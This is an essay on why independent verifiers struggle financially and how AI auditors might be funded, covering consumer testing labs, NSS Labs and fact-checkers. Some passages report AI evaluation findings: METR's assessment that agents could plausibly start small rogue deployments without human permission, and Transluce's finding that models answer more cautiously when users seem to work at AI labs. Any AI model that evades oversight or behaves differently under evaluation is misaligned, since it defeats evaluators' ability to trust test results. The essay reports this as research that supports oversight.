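# Why independent verification organizations struggle to survive, and how to fund AI auditors that stay independent

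## What independent verifiers do and who verifies AI systems

An independent verifier is an organization that checks another party's claims, products or conduct and reports the result to outsiders. Fact-checkers, credit rating agencies, test laboratories and financial auditors do this. In the past few years, a small number of organizations have started doing it for AI systems.

The safety mark on an electric kettle is a simple example of independent verification. A manufacturer sends a sample to a laboratory, which checks that it meets a written standard, for example that the insulation holds and the kettle switches off when it boils dry. If the sample passes, the manufacturer may print the laboratory's mark on the base. The laboratory is the verifier, the manufacturer is the audited party, and anyone who acts on the mark is a relying party, including the shopper, the shop and perhaps the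 shop's insurer. None of the relying parties could easily repeat the test. The manufacturer usually pays for it, but the shopper risks an electric shock if the laboratory is careless.

Some product marks don't involve an independent verifier. The CE mark on a kettle sold in the European Union is normally the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the rules. This is first-party assessment. In second-party assessment, a customer inspects its supplier, and in third-party assessment, an outsider with no stake in the sale does the checking. BSI, the British standards body, groups all three under "conformity assessment", the industry's term for the field.

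### Testing, auditing, rating and writing standards

People often use "audit" for several different jobs. *Conformity assessment*, a page of definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a test as determining one or more characteristics of an object. The result of a kettle test, for example, applies only to the kettle tested, and a second laboratory can repeat the test in an afternoon. An audit examines an organization, including its records, staff and habits. A factory audit might assess whether the ten-thousandth kettle will match the sample. A credit rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. That opinion is a forecast, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether the agency forecasts well.

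Standards writers decide what counts as safe without judging anyone's product. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so a company that wants one has to go to a separate certification body.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than 40 co-authors, uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. The "frontier AI audit" it proposes includes both, draws on non-public information, and covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company because a sound test of one model can still mislead. A developer may run dozens of variants, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product,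 and the flagship may behave better than the others.

### Two ways a verifier fails

A verifier can run out of money and close. Once a verdict is public, people can use it without paying, and the audited party has little reason to fund a check it might fail.

A verifier may instead stay open by pleasing those it judges, which is usually called capture. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision, because an auditor with a few very large clients knows how much revenue it would lose if one left. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron, the US energy company, and Wirecard, the German payments company, as examples of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few big clients. Unlike a verifier that has closed, a captured one can mislead relying parties, who keep acting on its verdicts.

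Verifiers can be captured even when they don't depend on fees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is funded by donations, so no AI company can threaten to stop paying it, but it needs companies to give it access. In early 2026 it examined risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about how the wish to keep good relations with the companies shaped this work. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some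 earlier arrangements.

How a verifier behaves depends a good deal on who pays it, who picks it, who rechecks its work, who writes its criteria, and who must act on its verdict. In the kettle example, the manufacturer both pays and picks the verifier, so it could try several laboratories and use only the most favourable result (verdict shopping). Ideally, an accreditation body, which formally recognizes laboratories as competent and impartial, rechecks the work. A standards committee writes the criteria, and kettle makers may well have seats on it. Perhaps nobody is legally required to act on the verdict, but a certification mark carries more weight when buyers avoid products without one. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, the US testing organization, as proof that companies will then pay for certification voluntarily.

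Hardly any of these questions are settled for AI, although six large companies have voluntarily agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

### What an AI evaluator does

Most outside evaluations so far have looked for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working code for a cyberattack or giving usable instructions for making a controlled substance. Evaluators increasingly test propensities too, such as a tendency to deceive, and they try to break the safeguards that block harmful requests.

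In METR's pilot, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working text a model generates before its answer), and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones but could not have made them highly robust against security measures, and it expected that limit to weaken within months.

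How much an evaluator can find depends on what the company lets it see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time.

An evaluator with black-box access sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect everything and retrain the model to test what it can do. An evaluator who can only use the public product may miss a dangerous capability because guardrails hide it, or because usage limits prevent enough runs for a statistically meaningful result. Information about training data and internal test results helps the evaluator find blind spots. Evaluators often have very little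 time. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

Companies have real reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to a rival, and every outside team takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and on-site rooms for reading documents.

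Auditors may need access to a company's people more than to its documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." But Chiodo also worries that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors in AI companies a recipe for "cultural capture". The access that makes an audit informative therefore also brings auditors closer to the people they audit, and I know of no arrangement in the field that fully avoids this.

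Unlike a kettle, an AI model may behave differently for its evaluators than for other users, so test results may not reflect ordinary use. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models gave different answers to the same tasks depending on the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Krywko reports that older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning text, which gave evaluators a clue, but newer models no longer do.

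Nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes all verify AI systems. The nonprofits include METR and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. Commercial firms, such as the consultancy Accenture, have begun to enter the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators of its models. The main government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tests before release have found problems that developers then fixed.

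Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments should do most of the auditing, because agencies struggle to hire and retain specialists and to keep up with AI companies. They also doubt a purely private system, and want private auditors under public supervision. Private auditors would struggle to hire specialists too, because the people who could do this work are the ones AI companies pay the most to hire.

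### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can report "no dangerous capability found" after three weeks of sending questions to a model or after three years inside the company. To show the difference, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. A level describes how much confidence an audit can give and does not grade the company, so auditors doing a high-AAL audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

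| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that only sophisticated methods bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
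| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; grey-box access, extensive documents, staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentation | Deception that subverts the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
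| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independently selected teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The biggest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-1 they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, while at AAL-2 they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they are examining is the one in use. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 address fraud, and AAL-4 is meant for situations like a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

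Independence requirements also rise with the level. AAL-1 requires little more than standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors with diversified revenue, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and company. AAL-3 requires that funding come from someone other than the audited party.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026 and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", which reaches well beyond AAL-1. It is less clear whether this amounts to AAL-2, which has an accreditation requirement, because in January an accreditation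 programme for frontier AI auditors was still only one of the proposal's recommendations.

### The case for outside checks, and the case against

AI companies publish long reports on the safety of their models. Outsiders mostly have to take these reports on trust because no common standard governs what the companies test or how they report it (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

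A review from May 2026 shows that a company's safety evidence can be flawed even when the company is trying. Anthropic had argued in a February risk report that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to some non-public material. It found that a survey of model use, part of the evidence, had too small a sample and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. I think this is decent but modest evidence for outside review, since the review made the conclusion better supported but didn't change it.

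Companies could publish more, but only up to a point. Anthropic notes that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Requiring publication can also backfire, because a company that knows outsiders will read its internal assessment may look less hard for problems. BSA, a software industry group, made this argument to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) gave it some weight. The agency still judged self-assessment unlikely to suffice, since companies may go easier on themselves than outsiders would.

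An outside verifier gets around the confidentiality problem by seeing information that the public cannot, but the public then has to trust the verifier. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know roughly what the redactions cover, but they have to trust METR about what the redacted evidence shows.

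Industry groups argued against compulsory audits in comments to the same agency, which are collected in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024). TechNet, a technology trade association, called mandatory independent audits premature. HRPA, a human-resources group, said that mature, auditable standards for bias in AI did not yet exist, and feared that audits could infringe intellectual property and deepen mistrust. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large US companies, wanted industry to assess itself. The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Others replied that this is small compared with the cost of developing the systems, and that lighter audits for smaller companies would reduce the burden. NTIA acknowledged the objections and concluded that the costs were manageable.

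These comments concerned all kinds of AI, including hiring software from small firms. Cost is a serious objection for a small firm but a weak one for companies that train frontier models. The complaint about missing standards is still the stronger one. In September 2026 Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit, and a verifier without agreed criteria may give a company a seal that means very little. But delaying verification until standards exist can also do harm. The United States made approval of medicines before sale mandatory only after a toxic preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937. Some checks can start before the standards are finished, as METR's did when it found the miscounted survey answer.

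## Charging the people who rely on the verdict

Under reader-pays, the people who use a verdict pay for it, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in verification. A laboratory funded by shoppers' subscriptions has no reason to favor a kettle maker, and it will lose subscribers if its advice keeps turning out badly. But this is the hardest model to survive on, because most of the people who benefit from a verdict never pay for it.

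### Why verdicts are hard to sell

Verdicts are expensive to produce, but copying them costs almost nothing. A product-testing laboratory has to buy samples and pay engineers before it has anything to sell, and then one paying reader can tell everyone in the office which kettle to avoid.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described another difficulty in 1962, in an essay on how markets reward invention. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. A laboratory could advertise that three of the 20 kettles it tested overheat, but shoppers want to know which three, and telling them gives the product away. Established verifiers get around this with their reputation, because readers who found the last report useful buy the next one, but a new verifier has no earlier reports for readers to judge it by.

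Some of the people who benefit may never hear of the verifier. If a bad review leads the manufacturer to redesign its kettle, every later customer gets a safer one, but the laboratory has no way to charge them.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and the result is worth $50 to each of 200,000 people because it helps them avoid a bad purchase. The test creates $10 million of value, five times its cost. If 3% of those people pay $40 for the report, the laboratory sells 6,000 copies and earns $240,000, which covers 12% of the cost. To break even at $40, it would need 50,000 buyers, a quarter of the people who benefit. Raising the price wouldn't close the gap, because 6,000 buyers would each have to pay $333 for a report worth $50 to them.

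The laboratory could sell many tests in one subscription. Ten such tests that each reach 3% of their audience would lose ten times as much as one, but bundling can help when readers value different tests. Suppose one reader would pay $50 for a test of washing machines and $10 for a test of mattresses, and another would pay the reverse. Selling the reports separately at $50 each brings in $100, because each reader buys only one. A $60 subscription to both brings in $120, and both readers see both verdicts. Subscribers also pay in advance, which gives the laboratory money to run the tests.

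A few large buyers could also cover the cost. If a bank sees a 5% chance that the verdict will save it from a $10 million mistake, the verdict is worth $500,000 to it, and four such banks can pay for the whole test. Each bank would still prefer the other three to pay, but four banks, unlike 200,000 shoppers, can sign a contract to share the cost before the test begins.

Large buyers may pay even more for exclusive access. An investor who learns before anyone else that a company's main product is dangerous can sell the shares before the price falls. That advantage lasts only while the verdict stays secret, so the laboratory recovers its $2 million by withholding the result from everyone else, to whom it is worth $10 million.

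### Two consumer laboratories that survive

Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests cars, appliances and other goods, refuses advertising and relies on money from its members and donors. Stiftung Warentest, a foundation set up by the German government, publishes the magazines *test* and *Finanztest* and has an endowment built up with public money. The table compares Consumer Reports' *Financials* with the accounts in Stiftung Warentest's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023).

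| | Consumer Reports, year to May 2025 | Stiftung Warentest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Income apart from investments | $244.4 million | €57.6 million |
| Subscriptions, magazines, books and other sales | $208.3 million (85%) | €50.2 million (87%) |
| Main other income | $32.5 million in contributions | €5.7 million from logo licences; €0.5 million from the government |
| Result before investment income | $0.2 million surplus | €3.1 million loss |
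| Investment income | $32.0 million | €6.9 million |

Both get most of their income from selling verdicts, and that income only roughly covers their costs, even though they are household names with decades-old reputations. Consumer Reports had an operating loss of $17.5 million the year before and closed the gap by cutting spending by almost $20 million. It had 4.59 million members in May 2025, about 5% fewer than a year earlier.

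Sales come to about $45 per member, close to the $40 price of the report in the example, but members get a very large bundle of test results. In the 2024 fiscal year, Consumer Reports tested more than 2,300 products and services in over 100 categories. Even if all $96.4 million it spent on content that year had gone to testing, the average would be about $42,000 per product, roughly a fiftieth of the $2 million test. Consumer Reports can therefore spread the cost of many fairly cheap tests over millions of people, while an AI auditor would sell a few very expensive tests to a much smaller audience.

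Finding readers is expensive too. Consumer Reports spent $56.2 million on promotion and marketing in the year to May 2025, or 27 cents for every dollar of sales. But it also held about $100 million that customers had paid in advance. These customers were buying verdicts that didn't exist yet because they trusted the earlier ones, which is how a good reputation solves Arrow's problem.

Most people who read Stiftung Warentest's magazine *test* don't buy it. Each issue reached 2.72 million people in 2023, but the foundation sold only about 312,000 print copies of an average issue, roughly one for every nine readers. Some of the other eight presumably live with a subscriber, so not all of them are lost sales. Online, the foundation sells both single reports and a flat-rate subscription. Subscription revenue grew by about 20% to €5.0 million, while revenue from single reports grew by about 14%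 to €3.3 million. This fits the argument for bundling, although the foundation also introduced a new online sales system that year.

The foundation also reduces the cost of its verdicts by testing televisions, headphones, smartphones and other electronics jointly with consumer organizations in other countries. The partners split the bill, and each can sell the results to its own readers. AI evaluators in different countries could do the same, since AI models usually vary less between countries than washing machines do.

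Stiftung Warentest takes money from companies as well as readers. Companies pay between €11,300 and €65,200 for a licence to use its logo in their advertising, and it signed 545 such contracts in 2023. They pay after the verdict, so they can't hire the foundation to test them or shop around for a better grade. But companies with poor grades have little reason to advertise them, so more generous grading would probably bring in more money. Licences provide about a tenth of the foundation's non-investment income, and it was still offering them in October 2026, according to Stiftung Warentest's *Werbung mit Tests* (2026). To limit misuse, the foundation retests some licensed products. It checked 72 in 2023 and found no changes it objected to.

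The federal government made its last grant in 2023, when the €180 million endowment was fully built up. The endowment turned that year's €3.1 million loss into a surplus of €3.7 million. It also helps the foundation survive the lawsuits that unfavorable verdicts bring. In its January 2021 issue, *test* rated a Pyrexx smoke detector deficient, and Pyrexx sued. The foundation withdrew the verdict three years later, after a court expert and its own advisers concluded that the test conditions had put the detector at a disadvantage. A verifier with no reserves might have gone bankrupt defending that verdict, or withdrawn it as soon as a lawyer wrote, even if it had been correct.

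### NSS Labs

NSS Labs, a company in Austin, Texas, tested security software and equipment for businesses. According to the complaint summarized in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2019), it began with public tests that compared competing products, and it sold the reports to users, potential users and the vendors themselves. One 2017 report cost $2,500 for the full comparison or $750 for a single company's results (Orange County Business Journal, *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*). At $2,500 a copy, a test that cost $2 million would need 800 sales to break even.

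NSS Labs also sold private tests to vendors under non-disclosure agreements, and this seems to have become its larger business. A former employee told Dark Reading that most of the revenue came from vendors (*NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions*, 2020). Bob Walder, the founder, said that vendors paid for the private tests but that the group tests were "on our dime". If both are right, the tested companies were indirectly paying for the comparisons that readers bought.

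Mixing public and private work led to a lawsuit. In April 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to privately test Falcon, its software for protecting computers. CrowdStrike considered the testing inaccurate, and NSS Labs ran a second round. While they were discussing a third, NSS Labs announced it would also test Falcon publicly. It got a copy through another customer, even though CrowdStrike's standard terms banned outsiders from using the software and customers from running competitive analyses.

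CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on February 10, 2017, four days before the lab planned to present the results at a large security conference. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication. The judge found no sign that NSS Labs had used confidential information from the private test, and agreed that the lab's business would be in jeopardy if any company that questioned its methods could stop a report. CrowdStrike could respond to the results in public, and the court thought readers would benefit from the debate. The report ranked Falcon 12th of 13 products and gave it a "caution" rating.

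In May 2019 NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike and retracted its test result for Falcon. It admitted that the test was incomplete and that Falcon's prevention features hadn't been properly enabled. SearchSecurity reported that it also apologized. The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraction was due to the evidence and how much to the cost of continuing the case. Customers had paid up to $2,500 for a comparison that NSS Labs later partly withdrew. Charging readers gives a verifier a reason to be accurate, but it doesn't ensure that the verifier has the money or skill to test accurately.

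Meanwhile, in September 2018, NSS Labs had filed its own lawsuit against the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members are mostly vendors. It accused them of a boycott. AMTSO had adopted a standard that required testers to disclose their plans to vendors before a test, which NSS Labs said would let vendors prepare for it. Symantec had announced that it would not deal with testers who didn't follow the standard.

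The California court dismissed the claims in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend them. The judge found no facts suggesting that AMTSO or ESET had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. NSS Labs had also failed to show how the alleged boycott damaged the market. It filed an amended complaint in October and dropped the case on December 3, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), Symantec's law firm. AMTSO then asked the court to make NSS Labs pay AMTSO's legal fees, Law360 reported.

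NSS Labs closed on October 15, 2020, citing "Covid-related impacts" on its website. Laura Lorek of Silicon Hills News, an Austin news site, reported that more than 40 people lost their jobs, six months after the company received a government pandemic loan of between $1 million and $2 million to keep its staff. Walder doubted that the pandemic was the main cause, because employees could test security products from home.

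*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (SearchSecurity, 2020) reports that, according to former employees, the company's money troubles started well before the pandemic. NSS Labs had raised $16 million from venture capital firms in 2016. In October 2019 it quietly sold itself to Consecutive, a private equity company, which left some former employees' shares almost worthless. One source said NSS Labs had been running out of cash. Some former employees thought the antitrust suit had been unwinnable and expensive, but they didn't know how much the company had spent on lawyers.

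Vikram Phatak, chief executive until 2018, gave Dark Reading a different explanation. He understood that "internal strife" at Consecutive had brought the company down, and he thought it could have survived without Consecutive's money in a normal year. He also blamed himself for bringing in venture capital to build a monitoring product for large companies, which sold poorly and distracted from testing. Another former employee said vendors had lost confidence in the tests, which put pressure on revenue. The executives kept the company's finances private, so outsiders can't tell which cause mattered most.

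NSS Labs is therefore not a clean test of reader-pays. Its accounts might show that subscriptions could have supported a smaller company with fewer lawsuits and no venture capital. The record does show that it sold reports to readers, took more money from the companies it was ranking, and had too little in reserve to fight them for long.

By then, buyers of security products also had a free alternative in MITRE, a US nonprofit that published evaluations of products whose vendors had volunteered for testing. The NSS Labs reports from 2013 to 2020 are now free too, through the *Research Library* of CyberRatings.org, which took over the collection in 2021. Giving away finished reports is sensible because an additional reader costs nothing, but it doesn't fund new tests.

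### Who might pay for AI audits

An AI auditor that charges its readers would also have to compete with free reports, such as those that METR already publishes with funding from donations. To sell an audit, the auditor would have to find readers facing an expensive decision that its verdict could change.

Large customers face such decisions. A hospital group choosing a model to summarize patient records wants to know how often the model invents a diagnosis, and a bank wants to know whether an attacker can trick an AI agent into moving money. A bad verdict might lead them to choose another supplier, keep a human in charge of approvals or demand better contract terms. Customers have much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the danger to them would be about the same whichever model they bought. An auditor funded by customers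 would therefore tend to test for harms to customers and neglect harms to everyone else, which are what METR and the government institutes mostly look for.

Investors decide whether to put money into an AI company and at what price, so they would care about an audit that found exaggerated safety claims or a weakness likely to bring lawsuits or a ban. A large investor can also make an audit a condition of investing, which might get the auditor access that other outsiders are denied. But investors have the strongest reason to keep bad news to themselves. Investor-paid credit ratings had the opposite problem, because subscribers shared the ratings they had bought.

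Access is a serious obstacle. Consumer laboratories can buy a kettle in a shop without telling the manufacturer. An AI auditor can similarly buy ordinary access to a public model, unless the terms of use forbid testing, as CrowdStrike's did. The Delaware court cited a 2016 US law that voids some contract terms of this kind, but did not decide whether it applied to CrowdStrike's. The auditor needs the company's consent to examine internal models and documents or interview staff, and few companies would share their secrets with someone who sells reports to their customers and investors. Charging readers would meet the AAL-3 requirement that the money come from someone other than the audited party, but it would not help the auditor get this internal access.

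Even if enough buyers paid for private reports, the public could stay poorly informed. A bank that learns of a dangerous flaw switches suppliers, while smaller customers who can't afford the report keep using the product. Companies usually publicize good results, so outsiders who see only the press releases could conclude that nearly every product does well. Cylance, for example, issued a press release about its "recommended" rating when NSS Labs ranked it third in the test that placed CrowdStrike 12th.

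Public buyers are the most promising customers for an audit that everyone can read. A health service or a defence ministry has to decide which AI products its staff may use, and one large contract can be worth far more than the audit. Insurers have similar money at stake, but they compete with each other. A government department usually has no competitors, so it loses little by publishing the verdict. It also has some reason to care about harms to people who never use the product, since those people are citizens too. Officials who have already signed a contract may not want to learn that they chose badly. A department can avoid most of that problem by paying for the audit before it chooses a supplier and committing in advance to publishing the result. The department may still end up as the auditor's only large customer.

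## Relying on a single large funder: the case of fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are journalists and researchers who test public claims, such as a politician's statistic or a viral post about vaccines, and publish their verdicts. Many have relied for years on income from one large customer. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, began paying them to check posts on its platforms. This was a form of reader-pays funding, since Meta used the verdicts to label its users' posts.

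### How Meta's programme worked

Facebook announced in 2016 that it wanted the stories on its site to be "authentic and meaningful", according to *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a history of its fact-checking programme. It hired outside organizations to rate the accuracy of stories and relied on the International Fact-Checking Network to certify those organizations, as The India Forum's *With Meta Pulling the Plug, are Indian Fact-Checkers at Risk?* explains. The network, which belongs to the US journalism nonprofit the Poynter Institute, requires its members to disclose their funding, ownership and methods, and to give enough sources for someone else to repeat each check.

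The International Fact-Checking Network wrote in a December 2025 newsletter that fact-checkers could label a false claim but could not take it down. Meta made any decision to remove a post.

Full Fact, a British charity, joined in January 2019. Its payment depends on how much checking it does for the programme, and came to £342,712 in 2025, according to Full Fact's *Funding*. By early 2025 nearly 160 fact-checking projects took part, about a third of those active worldwide, according to *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025), published by the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre.

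On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. One fact-checker said in *Fact-checkers face a limbo after Meta's policy shift* (Agrawal, 2025) that the American contracts, due to run until December 2025 or January 2026, would now end in March. Meta began testing notes that March, and three weeks later it made them public and shut the US programme down, according to *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). The American partners therefore had about three months' warning.

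The programme continued abroad. In early 2025 the fact-checkers' network expected Meta to phase it out worldwide by 2026, but Meta was still paying partners in September 2026. In August, under pressure from the European Union, Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check misinformation about the Spanish border at Ceuta, where nearly 100 people had died in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*).

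On September 9, 2026, Meta started testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It hopes the notes will end the need for paid fact-checking there, but it gave no date. The test does not include Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region. In *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina* (Reta, 2026), Ivan Paganotti, a journalism professor in São Paulo, said Brazilian regulation had forced platforms to develop ways of controlling and verifying content. The 14 organizations in the region that work for Meta now have to plan their budgets without knowing when it will stop paying them.

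### What happened to the fact-checkers

The figures come from the International Fact-Checking Network's annual member surveys, reported in *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) and *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). The network ran the survey for 2024 between January 22 and February 7, 2025, just after Zuckerberg's announcement, and the one for 2025 between February 3 and 15, 2026.

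| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations that answered | 141 in 67 countries | 141 in 71 countries |
| Share of all members | 80.6% | 77.5% |
| Took part in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Average share of income from Meta | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of income from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average share of income from TikTok | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Income fell | 15.6% | 45.3% |
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

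The average shares are rough. Each organization's sources should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to about 172% for 2024 and 128% for 2025. The network may have averaged each source only over the organizations that received money from it. Part of the fall in Meta's share could therefore come from how people filled in the form.

In 2025, 56.9% of fact-checking organizations reported getting at least half their income from a single source, and only 10.9% had no source above 24%. Among those that reported their Meta income, 37.7% got more than half their revenue from Meta's programme. 67.2% of organizations called themselves financially vulnerable, and another 8.8% said they were in crisis, for example because they had trouble meeting payroll or risked closing within six months. These figures are self-reported, and the network that collects them also certifies its members and funds about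 half of them.

Organizations that have closed don't answer surveys, so the Duke count is a useful check. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped in 2025. In 2024, 13 opened and 13 stopped. The total fell from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 441 at the end of 2025, and to 437 on June 1, 2026.

That is a loss of about 5% in 2025, which is small for an industry where three quarters of organizations describe themselves as vulnerable or worse. The closures were spread fairly evenly across regions, even though Meta had withdrawn only from the United States, where the count fell from 65 to 61. Some closures had other causes. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. When a big funder leaves, a fact-checker seems more likely to shrink than to close, at least in the first year.

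### More readers and less money

In the same year, 62% of organizations gained audience and only 13.9% lost any. Very little of this growth could turn into income, because 96.4% of organizations put no fact-checks behind a paywall. Meta's payments didn't depend on how many people read a fact-check either, if Full Fact's terms are typical.

Fact-checkers named short videos as the best way to reach new people, but much of that new audience watches on platforms the fact-checkers don't own. Angie Drobnic Holan, the network's director, told its 2026 conference that "AI-generated summaries and monopolistic platforms" had undercut fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Only 2.9% of organizations had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, while 62.8% let AI companies' crawlers copy their websites.

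Reader donations help a little. Full Fact has more than 2,000 monthly donors, and individual gifts, with the tax relief on them, brought in £426,692 in 2025, or 14% of its income. Charging for access would probably defeat the purpose, because the people most likely to believe a false post are unlikely to subscribe to a fact-checker. Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, said Meta's labels reached people who would never have come to Full Fact's website.

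### From one dependence to another

Grants became fact-checkers' largest source of income in 2025, mostly because Meta's share shrank. The share from grants rose by less than one percentage point, and grants turned out to be no safer than Meta's funding.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) used to fund journalism in many poorer countries. Poynter (2025) reported that in early 2025 the US government froze its grants to news organizations around the world, and the agency's programme then ended. Olivia Sohr of Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organization, said that many journalism grants in Latin America had ended too.

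Dulamkhorloo Baatar, a Mongolian journalist, lost funding from both Meta and USAID. Meta was the main source of income for her Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, and USAID was a major supporter of a journalism centre she also leads, according to *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026). To keep going, she took on work with government bodies and private companies, including a project with the police against online scams. She says she has protected her editorial independence, but working with the police may make it harder for a fact-checker to check what they say.

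A fact-checking organization that got a third of its income each from a technology company, a government agency and a private foundation would have looked diversified. It would still have been in trouble in 2025, because the change of government in Washington affected all three. The new administration closed USAID's programme. When President Trump was asked whether Zuckerberg had ended the US fact-checking programme because of Trump's threats, he answered "Probably". Foundations also held back, and Frankel described "real nervousness" among them after Trump returned to office.

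### Full Fact and Logically

Full Fact lost its funding from Google, although it had worried about Meta. In 2024 it received over £1 million from Google or funds that Google supports, more than a third of its £2.9 million income. Full Fact (2025) announced in October that Google had cut or not renewed all of this support. Full Fact thought Google wanted to please the US administration. At the end of that year it cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. In *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, Frankel told Tobitt (2026) that Full Fact had kept all its main activities but was probably publishing fewer fact-checks.

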